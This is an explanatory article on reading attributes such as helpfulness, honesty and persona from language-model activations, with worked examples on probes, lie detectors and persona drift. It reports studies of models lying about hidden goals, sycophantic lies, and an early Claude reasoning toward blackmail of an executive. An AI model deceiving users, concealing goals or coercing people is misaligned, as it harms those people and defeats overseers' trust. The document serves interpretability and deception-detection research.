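# Reading attributes such as helpfulness from a language model's activations: representation reading and LatentQA

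## Hidden activations and the attributes people try to read from them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Because the model's next words depend on its activations, researchers have tried to read properties of the model directly from them, such as whether it is being honest or helpful, whether it is flattering the user, and what character it is presenting. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. One approach, representation reading, turns an activation into a score for a chosen attribute. Another, LatentQA, trains a second language model to answer questions about the activation in ordinary sentences.

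### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may become several tokens, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Each token starts out as a fixed list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries.

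The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. A layer computes two updates for each token and adds them to the list that came in:

activation after this layer = activation after the previous layer + attention update + MLP update

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update depends only on the token's own list, while the attention update brings in information from other tokens. In a model with 32 layers, a message of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, one for each token at each layer. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's activation into a score for every possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

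In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's activation, each a shorter list of numbers than the activation itself. It measures how closely the current token's query matches the key of each token up to that point, turns these matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's activation. For example, if the current token is "it" and the weight on "contract", six words back, is 0.9, most of what attention adds to the activation of "it" comes from "contract".

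An activation can therefore hold a lot of information about text far before its own token. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) show this in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared two versions of a message in which a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The versions differ only in the first digit of the dose, which is either 1000 or 8000 milligrams. At that digit, early layers showed no systematic difference in a score for "terrified". In later layers the scores diverged, most sharply at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The colon is the same character in both versions, so its scores differed because attention had carried information about the dose forward to it.

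### Directions, projections, steering and probes

We can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Much of the work on attributes relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to one direction in this space. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list concepts that models encode in curved or other more complicated shapes.

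A direction that stands for an attribute is a reading vector. To score an activation, one multiplies it with the reading vector entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the projection. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the reading vector for helpfulness were (0.6, 0.8, 0):

| Activation | Numbers | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 5) | 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0 |
| B | (−1, 0.5, 5) | −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2 |
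| B after steering | (0.2, 2.1, 5) | 0.12 + 1.68 + 0 = 1.8 |

A scores higher than B. The third entry is the largest in both, but it doesn't affect the scores because the reading vector has a zero there. To tell whether a score of 2.0 indicates helpfulness, someone has to compare it with the scores of texts whose helpfulness is already known.

The last row shows steering, which means deliberately changing an activation. Here, twice the reading vector has been added to B. The model continues computing from the changed activation, and the researcher observes how its behavior changes. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Steering with a "blissful" vector on the tokens of some activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with a "hostile" vector lowered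 them by 303. Projection alone can't show such effects because it doesn't change the model's activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier closely related to the reading vector. It computes a weighted sum of an activation's values, using weights learned from activations with known labels, then adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. With the weights above and a constant of −1, activation A would get 73% and B 23%. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a linear classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Such accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it, or that the probe may have learned something merely correlated with the property.

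### Four things "helpful" can mean

Suppose a user pastes in a story about a woman who drives an injured stranger to hospital, and asks how many words the story has. A researcher projects the activations of the story onto a reading vector for helpfulness and gets a high score. "The model is helpful" could then be shorthand for any of these claims:

- the text the model is reading describes help;
- the model is presenting a helpful persona, that is, a helpful character;
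- the model's next answer will be useful to the user;
- the model has a lasting disposition to help, which would also show in other conversations.

The score supports the claim about the text. It would be about the same if the user had told the model to be rude, if the word count had been wrong, or if a developer had trained the model to sabotage a different kind of request.

Experiments support the distinction between attributes of the text and attributes of the coming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors for 171 emotions by having Claude write stories about characters who feel them and averaging the activations. They then wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the mood of a fitting answer, such as a message from someone who has just put a whole retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. Scores at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with scores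 at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Scores at the colon also correlated more strongly with the emotional tone of the reply itself (0.87, against 0.59 for the end of the user's message). This comparison used only eight prompts and measured emotions rather than helpfulness. But anyone who derives a helpfulness vector from descriptions of help faces the same problem, and has to decide which token to read before they can interpret the score.

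Reading at the right token does not by itself identify whose attribute is being read. In the same experiments, the vector for the current speaker's emotion was nearly the same whether the speaker was the human, the Assistant, or a character named only "Person 1" or "Person 2". This fits the account of chat assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), in which a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, into the character that users meet. On this account, a high helpfulness score during a reply would describe the character the model is simulating. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying model also has goals of its own.

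The persona can also change with the instructions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often get a model to produce deceptive text by placing it in a fictional scenario, which makes it hard to tell whether the model intends to deceive or is following an instruction to act. The same problem arises with helpfulness when a model plays a kindly doctor in a story.

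Usefulness is harder to read from activations than persona because it depends on things outside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusal from correctness on this basis. A model's activations must encode its decision to refuse, but they need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that depends on the world. In that study, using activations added about three percentage points or less to the accuracy of the best prediction of correctness from the prompt, which was within the noise.

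*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that using activations gave small but real gains over using outputs alone. It measured the gains in AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On multiple-choice questions, activations raised the AUC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. The gains were under 0.005 on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, but outputs alone were already close to a perfect score there. Correctness is also only part of usefulness, because a correct answer may address a question the user did not mean to ask.

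*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which gave representation reading its name, similarly distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model asserts what it believes, so an honest model with mistaken beliefs will state falsehoods.

A single activation is poor evidence for a lasting disposition, the most ambitious of the four claims. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent emotional state, one that would show at every token even when the emotion wasn't relevant. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. Its accuracy across fifteen emotions ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little recognisable emotion, and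 the team suspected that it had learned quirks of its training data. They concluded that a persistent state, if there is one, probably takes a nonlinear form or sits in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

Dispositions also pose a conceptual problem, because they concern what would happen in situations that have not arisen. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be misleading its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. To find out, one has to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model has to be tested in varied situations, to see whether it still helps when the user cannot check the work or when its instructions reward something else.

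### Three forms of reading

The simplest reading is a score, which Zou and colleagues compute by projecting a new text's activations onto the reading vector. They find this vector with a procedure they call linear artificial tomography, which compares activations from contrasting texts. For a concept such as truthfulness, they usually read activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model predicts. For something the model does, such as lying, they read activations at every token of the response. The result can be a single number or a grid with one score for each layer at each token.

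A reading can also be an answer to a question. LatentQA trains a second language model, called the decoder, to take an activation from the target model and a question, such as "How does the assistant craft its responses?", and reply in a sentence. The researcher can change the question without collecting new examples or computing a new vector.

The remaining form is a free description, which suits a researcher who does not know what to look for. A natural language autoencoder produces one without requiring a question. It pairs a model that turns activations into text with another that rebuilds the activations from that text.

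A decoder that answers in sentences can describe a wider range of attributes than a single score, but its answers are harder to check. Researchers can test a score against labelled examples because it has only one meaning. A sentence can contain several claims, some true of the target model and some not, and the decoder is itself a language model that writes fluently whether or not the activation supports what it writes.

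### Why not just read the output?

For many purposes the output is enough, and reading it is cheaper. The case for activations rests on situations where the text leaves the question open. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built the clearest one. They took two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One model had the goal from its training, so its denial was a lie, while the other had a different goal and told the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts separated the lie from the honest answer. A probe on the activations separated them with an AUC of 0.995. (It was a small neural network, more elaborate than a linear probe.)

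Activations can also encode knowledge that is missing from a model's answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on activations to estimate economic statistics, using only a few dozen labelled examples. The estimates were often more accurate than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. This advantage also appeared for statistics with no labelled examples, so the labels do not fully explain it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared a linear probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, and found that models can encode which of two things causes the other even when their answers do not show it.

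Tone can mislead in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether an early version of Claude would resort to blackmail after discovering an executive's affair. The score for "desperate" ran high while the model reasoned, but the email it then drafted to the executive was composed and deniable. Someone who saw only the email would have missed the urgency, which was clear from the model's written reasoning because it stated the plan explicitly.

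Researchers disagree about how often activations add anything to a full transcript. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how the model would behave if the circumstances changed. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

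## Finding a direction for an attribute from contrasting examples

The reading vector for helpfulness in the earlier example had invented numbers. To get a real one, researchers run a model on more helpful and less helpful examples, record its activations, and compute a direction that separates the two groups. The calculation is short, but choosing the examples is harder because they usually differ in other ways, and the direction also reflects those differences.

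### Linear artificial tomography, step by step

Zou and colleagues designed linear artificial tomography by analogy with brain scanning. They present a stimulus, record the activity it produces, and fit a simple linear model to the recordings.

In representation reading, researchers place each stimulus in a template, with different templates for concepts and functions. A concept is something the model can recognise in a text, such as truthfulness. The concept template tells the model to consider the amount of the concept in a text, gives the text, and stops after "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", when the model is about to make the judgement that the researchers want to read. When they gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B descriptions of better and worse situations without the template, the accuracy of the readings dropped sharply.

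A function is something the model does, such as lying. Its template has two versions with opposite instructions. For honesty, the user tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and both versions use the same statement as the model's reply. For power-seeking, the instructions describe "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or "a docile, power-aversive" one. For helpfulness, the two versions could ask for a helpful and an unhelpful assistant.

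The next step for a concept is to record activations at the last token of the prompt. For a function, activations are recorded at every token of the reply, because the model has to keep performing the function as it writes. A 20-token reply therefore yields 20 pairs of activations, each pairing the same token under the two instructions.

The team then subtracted one activation in each pair from the other. For a function, both activations came from the same point in the same reply, so most of the subject matter cancelled out. For a concept, the team usually paired texts at random, without labels. Between 5 and 128 pairs were typically enough. The team normalised the differences and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which they varied most. This direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector.

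For functions there is one more detail, which is to reverse the sign of every second difference:

reading vector = first principal component of d₁, −d₂, d₃, −d₄, …

PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of all the points. If "honest minus dishonest" gave nearly the same result for every pair, subtracting the average would remove the shared difference the researcher was looking for. Alternating the signs keeps the average close to zero, so the shared difference becomes the main source of variation. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a variant that flips the signs at random. Random pairs of texts don't need flipping, because the text with more of the concept already comes first about half the time.

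PCA does not determine the sign of the vector it finds. A vector and its opposite describe the variation equally well, so someone has to use labelled examples to choose the sign that gives the helpful ones higher scores. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes choosing the sign separately at each layer, by majority vote of the labelled examples. The procedure also produces one reading vector per layer, and labelled examples are needed to choose among them. For concepts such as risk, Zou and colleagues used 50 pairs to find the direction and another 25 to pick the layer. They call the method unsupervised, but it needs a few labels for these final choices.

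To score a new text, they put it in the same template, normalise its activation as before, and project the result onto the reading vector.

### Choosing the token and the layer

The last token is a convenient place to read a concept, but what the user says can easily sway the reading there. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding a remark in which the user guesses at the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat, the remark lowered accuracy at judging which of two situations was happier from 79.2% to 67.8% when they read the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% when they read the word "happiness", a few tokens earlier. But on science questions in the 70-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell more at one of the earlier tokens than at the last one.

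Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose which token's activations to use by experiment. They had LLaMA-2 models label simple statements as true or false, then copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. An activation carried relevant information if copying it moved the model's answer towards "true". In the 13B model, some of these activations were at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model seems to summarise the sentence. They preferred the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

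Their work also shows why the layer matters. They compared statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China" with the same statements containing "not". In early layers of the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. One explanation is that the earlier layers encode something like close association, which correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. Someone who used only plain statements and an early layer would get a clean separation but a reading vector for the wrong attribute.

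Middle layers tend to work best. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that accuracy peaked about halfway through each of three small models. But validation examples can lead to a poor choice of layer if they share the quirks of the training examples. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt earlier lie detectors, using such examples would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two of them. The researchers instead chose layers 22 and 36 using a separate set of role-played lies.

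In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, the choice of layer changed a 13B model's score by 10 points, from 54.2% at the layer chosen in advance to 64.2% at the layer that turned out to be best. Only the first figure is a fair estimate of how the method would do on new questions.

### Difference of means and supervised probes

A simpler way to get a reading vector is to average the activations of the helpful examples and subtract the average for the unhelpful ones. This method, called difference of means, requires a label for every example, but the examples don't have to be paired.

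Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the average difference, helpful minus unhelpful, is the best fixed vector to add to the unhelpful activations, in the sense that it brings them closest to their helpful partners in average squared distance. PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most, which may reflect how the pairs differ from one another rather than what they have in common.

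Im and Li also compared the methods by steering Llama-7B-Chat on seven behaviours. On questions about accepting correction from humans, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time when steered with the difference of means, 82% with a classifier's weights, and 68% with PCA. However, their PCA formula leaves out the alternating signs, so the comparison may understate how well the original PCA method works.

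The usual supervised probe is logistic regression, the kind of linear probe described earlier. Marks and Tegmark point out a weakness that arises when a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. The unrelated feature then interferes with the truth score, and logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. This helps it sort the examples, but its direction no longer matches the model's direction for truth. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) illustrates the same effect with two elongated clouds of points, where the line that best separates the clouds is not perpendicular to the line joining their centres.

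The methods differ when researchers use their directions to change a model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark's probes had very similar accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary. But adding the difference of means to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements moved the model 85% of the way to its verdict on true ones, compared with 33% for the logistic regression direction. The gap was smaller in the 70B model (81% and 61%), and it reversed when they tried to make the model treat true statements as false. *MURANO* (2026) replicated the 85% result, with a figure of 88%. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern with directions for how good or bad a situation is. Logistic regression was the most accurate but had almost no effect on behaviour, while the difference of means did best across their tests, which covered several of the four kinds of evidence they distinguish.

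The evidence is more mixed if the aim is only to classify texts. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on another dataset, HaluEval. In Google's Gemma-2-2b, the difference of means reached an AUC of 0.62 and logistic regression 0.67. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for how activations vary within each group, reached 0.70, and a small neural network 0.74. But in a Qwen model tested on PopQA, a dataset about obscure people and things, the difference of means scored highest, at 0.67, and the neural network lowest, at 0.57.

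The difference of means is therefore a sensible starting point when labelled examples are available, especially if the goal is also to steer the model. PCA is useful when labels are scarce, since it needs only enough to choose the direction's sign and the layer. A supervised probe is better when there are many labelled examples and the new texts will closely resemble them. None of these methods can distinguish the intended attribute from something that always accompanies it in the examples.

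### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The first is larger when an answer is more helpful, and the second is larger when the answer is longer, but the researcher doesn't know this. Three helpful answers have activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 1), and three unhelpful ones have (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

The helpful answers average (4, 1.33) and the unhelpful ones average (1.33, 1.33). The difference is (2.67, 0), which points along the helpfulness axis, and scaling it to length 1 gives the reading vector (1, 0). Linear artificial tomography would give the same direction, because pairing the answers in order gives differences of (2, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 0). A natural cut-off is 2.67, the score halfway between the two averages.

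Now suppose that the helpful answers also happen to be longer, at (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 3), while the unhelpful ones stay the same. The helpful average becomes (4, 3.33) and the difference (2.67, 2). Scaled to length 1, the reading vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the halfway cut-off is 3.53. It still separates all six training answers perfectly, but more than a third of its weight is now on length. Here is how the two vectors classify four answers:

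| Answer | Activation | Score with (1, 0), cut-off 2.67 | Score with (0.8, 0.6), cut-off 3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, helpful | (3, 1) | 3.0, helpful | 3.0, unhelpful |
| Long, helpful | (4, 4) | 4.0, helpful | 5.6, helpful |
| Short, unhelpful | (1, 2) | 1.0, unhelpful | 2.0, unhelpful |
| Long, unhelpful | (1.5, 6) | 1.5, unhelpful | 4.8, helpful |

The second vector gives the long, unhelpful answer a higher score than one of the helpful answers it was built from, (3, 3), which scores only 4.2. It also classifies a short, helpful answer as unhelpful. A more elaborate method wouldn't solve the problem. Logistic regression on these six answers would give helpfulness and length equal weight, which is worse.

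Better examples solve this problem. If the researcher adds the three short helpful answers from the first set and three long unhelpful answers at (1, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 3), the helpful and unhelpful groups have the same average length. The difference of means is again (2.67, 0), and the long unhelpful answer at (1.5, 6) falls below the cut-off.

### Choosing the examples

The contrasting examples should include some in which the attribute is separated from features that might correlate with it. For helpfulness, these are curt answers that solve the problem and long, friendly ones that don't. Testing on held-out examples from the same collection won't reveal that a direction tracks length instead of helpfulness, because length predicts helpfulness in those examples too.

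Real datasets have the same problem. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth was strongly correlated with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text (r = 0.85). Adding "not" to the statements reversed the correlation (r = −0.63), since "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but contains the familiar association between Paris and France. Probes trained on both the original and negated statements generalized better to other statements than probes trained only on the originals.

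Bhandari and colleagues found a way to balance a whole class of features at once. They had a model answer trivia questions, appended either "True" or "False" to each answer, and had a probe predict whether the appended word was right. Correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to get the right word, so the answer's length, its style, or the appended word alone can't help the probe. To beat chance, it must combine the word with something the activations encode about the answer's correctness.

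In two of the three models, probes trained on ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels did better, sometimes only slightly, on new questions from the same dataset. On other datasets, probes trained on balanced labels did better in five of six comparisons. For Gemma, the AUC on HaluEval was 0.74 with balanced labels and 0.65 with ordinary ones. These results are consistent with the ordinary probes relying partly on features specific to the first dataset. However, the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

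### Truthfulness and honesty

An honest model can state falsehoods if its beliefs are mistaken. A model can also be dishonest while stating a truth. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is being dishonest if it answers "Canberra" because the user seems to expect that.

A model may state a falsehood because it lacks the correct information, which Zou and colleagues call a capability failure, or even though it has that information, which they call dishonesty. A test that only compares answers with an answer key can't distinguish the two. Zou and colleagues tried to distinguish them by reading truthfulness as a concept, to see which answers the model represents as true, and honesty as a function, to see whether its statements are sincere.

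### The 2023 results on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version Zou and colleagues used, the model has to pick the one correct answer from several. They compared three ways of getting an answer from LLaMA-2-Chat models. The standard way picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The second asks the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale. The third projects each answer's activation onto a truthfulness vector and picks the answer with the highest score.

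They built this vector from three different sources: 50 examples from a set of school science questions, 5 examples written by the 13B model itself, and 6 sample questions that came with the original test, each with a true and a false answer. The first two sources also required another 25 and 5 examples to choose the sign and layer, while the third reused its own six. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

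| Method | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Model's own rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| Vector from 50 science examples | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| Vector from 5 generated examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| Vector from 6 sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

Reading the activations beat the standard method by 14 to 40 percentage points. Zou and colleagues concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that they score low under the standard method largely because they knowingly give answers that contradict it. Similar results from such different sources support the first conclusion.

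The second is less secure, because asking the 70B model for a rating closed about 29 of the 40 points. Much of the gap therefore reflects how the standard test extracts an answer. The most probable text may not be what a model would say if asked for its view. In the 13B model, the vector from science examples did slightly worse than asking. The clearest gain over asking was in the 7B model, at 23 to 27 points.

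The small samples also made the results unstable. With the science examples, accuracy in the two smaller models had a standard deviation of four points or more across 15 trials. On other question-answering benchmarks, the vector was more accurate on average than prompting with the same number of worked examples, but a few runs did much worse. Zou and colleagues explain that the examples in a random sample sometimes shared a superficial feature, and the first principal component then captured that feature, much as it captured length in the two-dimensional example.

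### A lie detector that works token by token

For honesty, the team used the function template with true statements about the world, spoken by an "honest" or a "dishonest" person. The resulting vector distinguished the two instructions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. The team then scanned the first 40 tokens of two replies that Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, gave without being told how to behave. In the first reply the model admits to copying homework, and in the second it claims that a killing was self-defence. The second reply showed visibly more dishonest activity across layers and tokens.

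They turned this into a detector by reversing the sign of the honesty score and summing it over the 20 middle layers, which gave one number per token. In one example, a student received a D− and threw away the teacher's gradebook. When asked what grade to report, the model answers D−, but the detector still responds at that token. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, so it came close to lying. When the user adds that the student can't afford a bad grade, the model reports a B+ and the detector responds more strongly.

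The detector also responded when the model only discussed lying, as in the phrase "too high that it would raise suspicion", which would cause false alarms in practice. These demonstrations used selected scenarios, and Zou and colleagues left a comprehensive evaluation to later work.

### How well such directions carry over to new data

Later studies found that models encode a good deal of information about truth, and that some of it carries over between topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B and 70B using only statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. The probes then judged whether statements about Spanish vocabulary were true with over 95% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models. In those models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on short question answering.

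Similar wording doesn't seem to explain these results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict truth from the text alone and scored close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. A predictor trained on the statements about cities scored 35% on their negations, because each negation repeats a city and country from the training statements with the opposite label.

Probes can work poorly when the new data involve a different reason for saying something false. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they were close to chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

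The probes did equally badly when Ying and colleagues reused the "dishonest person" instruction from 2023. In this test, true statements counted as lies because they broke the pretence the user had asked for. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that both broad and narrow truth directions exist, and that training on one kind of example yields a mixture of the two.

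Chat training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the factual and fictional categories detected these lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the 70B base model and 0.62 after chat training.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested the 2023 honesty vector on Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant. The vector separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.92 when the true answers came from the normal assistant and the false ones from the characters. In that comparison, the difference in instructions was enough to tell true answers from false ones. When both kinds of answer followed the same character's instructions, the AUC fell to 0.82.

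They then tested whether the vector responds to obedience instead of truth. In these examples, the model is told to do a sum and put the result in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The AUC was 0.07, so the vector almost always gave the higher honesty score to the wrong answer that followed the instruction. This is understandable because all the statements in the 2023 examples were true, so the "honest" person was following the instruction and the "dishonest" person was breaking it. Honesty and obedience went together in every pair, just as helpfulness and length did in the two-dimensional example.

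Von Klinski and colleagues fixed much of this by changing the examples. They trained a linear probe on simple facts, their negations, and questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. When true and false answers followed the same character's instructions, the probe's AUC was 0.98. It was also perfect on the bracket test, but this is weaker evidence because they had designed the training examples to remove this confusion. Passing such tests also doesn't guarantee that a detector will work in other settings. In Gemma 4, a different detector, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "Did you lie?", was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones, but its AUC on the role-played characters was 0.17.

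## Scoring traits and persona drift during a conversation

The lie detectors described above scored statements that researchers already knew to be true or false. Live conversations have no such labels. Researchers compute a new score at every turn, either to track a trait such as empathy or to detect when a model drifts from its default persona. The established reading closest to helpfulness measures how near a model is to that persona, the helpful Assistant.

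### Which tokens to score, and on what scale

Researchers can score a trait from the model's activations either just before it answers or during the answer. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, use the activation at the last token of the user's prompt, so they can update a display before the model starts its answer. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, average the activations over all the tokens of the answer.

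The earlier score reflects the model's state as it starts writing, including any effect of the user's latest message. The average also reflects the words the model then wrote, so it partly measures text that anyone could read. Averaging dilutes brief changes, since one hostile sentence in a twenty-sentence reply contributes only about a twentieth of the average. *Don't Ask* (2026) records both kinds of score within a single turn and treats them as separate measurements.

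The scale matters as well, because a longer reading vector produces larger projections. Karny and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the squared length of the vector:

score = (activation · vector) / (length of vector)²

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the helpful answers averaged (4, 1.33), the unhelpful ones averaged (1.33, 1.33), and the vector between them was (2.67, 0). On the new scale, the helpful average scores 1.5 and the unhelpful average 0.5. The gap between the two averages is always 1, which makes different traits easier to compare. But the midpoint in this example is 1.0, so a score of 0.4 is positive but still on the unhelpful side. Anyone who labels positive scores "empathetic" and negative ones "unempathetic" therefore needs to know where the midpoint is.

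Some models need a further correction. In Google's Gemma 3, a single entry of the activation accounts for much of the variation. *Don't Ask* therefore divides each entry by its variance. Without this step, the separation between the two ends of a trait collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set out to map the characters a model can play and find where its default persona sits among them. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They began with 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), which the team combined with 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", to get 1,200 replies per role. Another language model judged whether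 each reply took on the role fully, partly or not at all, and the team discarded the replies that didn't take it on at all.

They averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies, which gave one vector per role, or two if there were enough of both full and partial performances. PCA on these 377 to 463 vectors then found the main ways the characters differ. Explaining 70% of the variation took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

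The leading component was much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between any two of them. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The team then added the model's default persona, using its answers to the same questions without a role. The default persona was 3% of the way in from the end of the roles' range on the leading component, and at least 27% of the way in on each of the next nine.

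This suggested a more direct definition, which is a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the fully role-playing vectors

At the middle layer, the axis and the leading component have a cosine similarity above 0.71 (1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles). Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means for other models, where the leading component may capture something else. In Qwen, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end of the axis, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other end.

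The axis seems to exist before chat training. When the team ran the same texts through the base version of Gemma, the leading component was nearly identical to the chat model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. This fits the persona selection account described earlier.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because there are many ways of not being the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction but used it only to measure models on a scale, without claiming that it was the unique direction for the Assistant persona. It found that internal features linked to storytelling also move a model along this scale. A model may therefore score low because it is narrating a story, even if it hasn't adopted a new character.

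### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is an unrequested departure from a model's default persona. To study it, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The target models stayed close to the Assistant end when they helped with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

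Low scores followed messages in which users pushed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experience, asked for a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for limited tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept scores high.

Persona drift appears to be more an immediate reaction to the user's latest message than a gradual slide. The content of that message predicted much of the variation in the score of the next reply (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The score can therefore recover quickly when the conversation returns to ordinary topics. In one example, Qwen began by playing a broker who helps with insider trading, and its score recovered as the user asked for ordinary explanations. When the user then asked about obtaining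 a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

Coding may be less safe than these short chats suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) looked for drift in the outputs of 23 models from 10 organisations during long coding-agent sessions. Some models drifted substantially, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone, while their answers to factual control questions barely changed. Compressing the session's history did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely reversed it. These measurements came from text, so they don't show whether the models also moved along the Assistant Axis.

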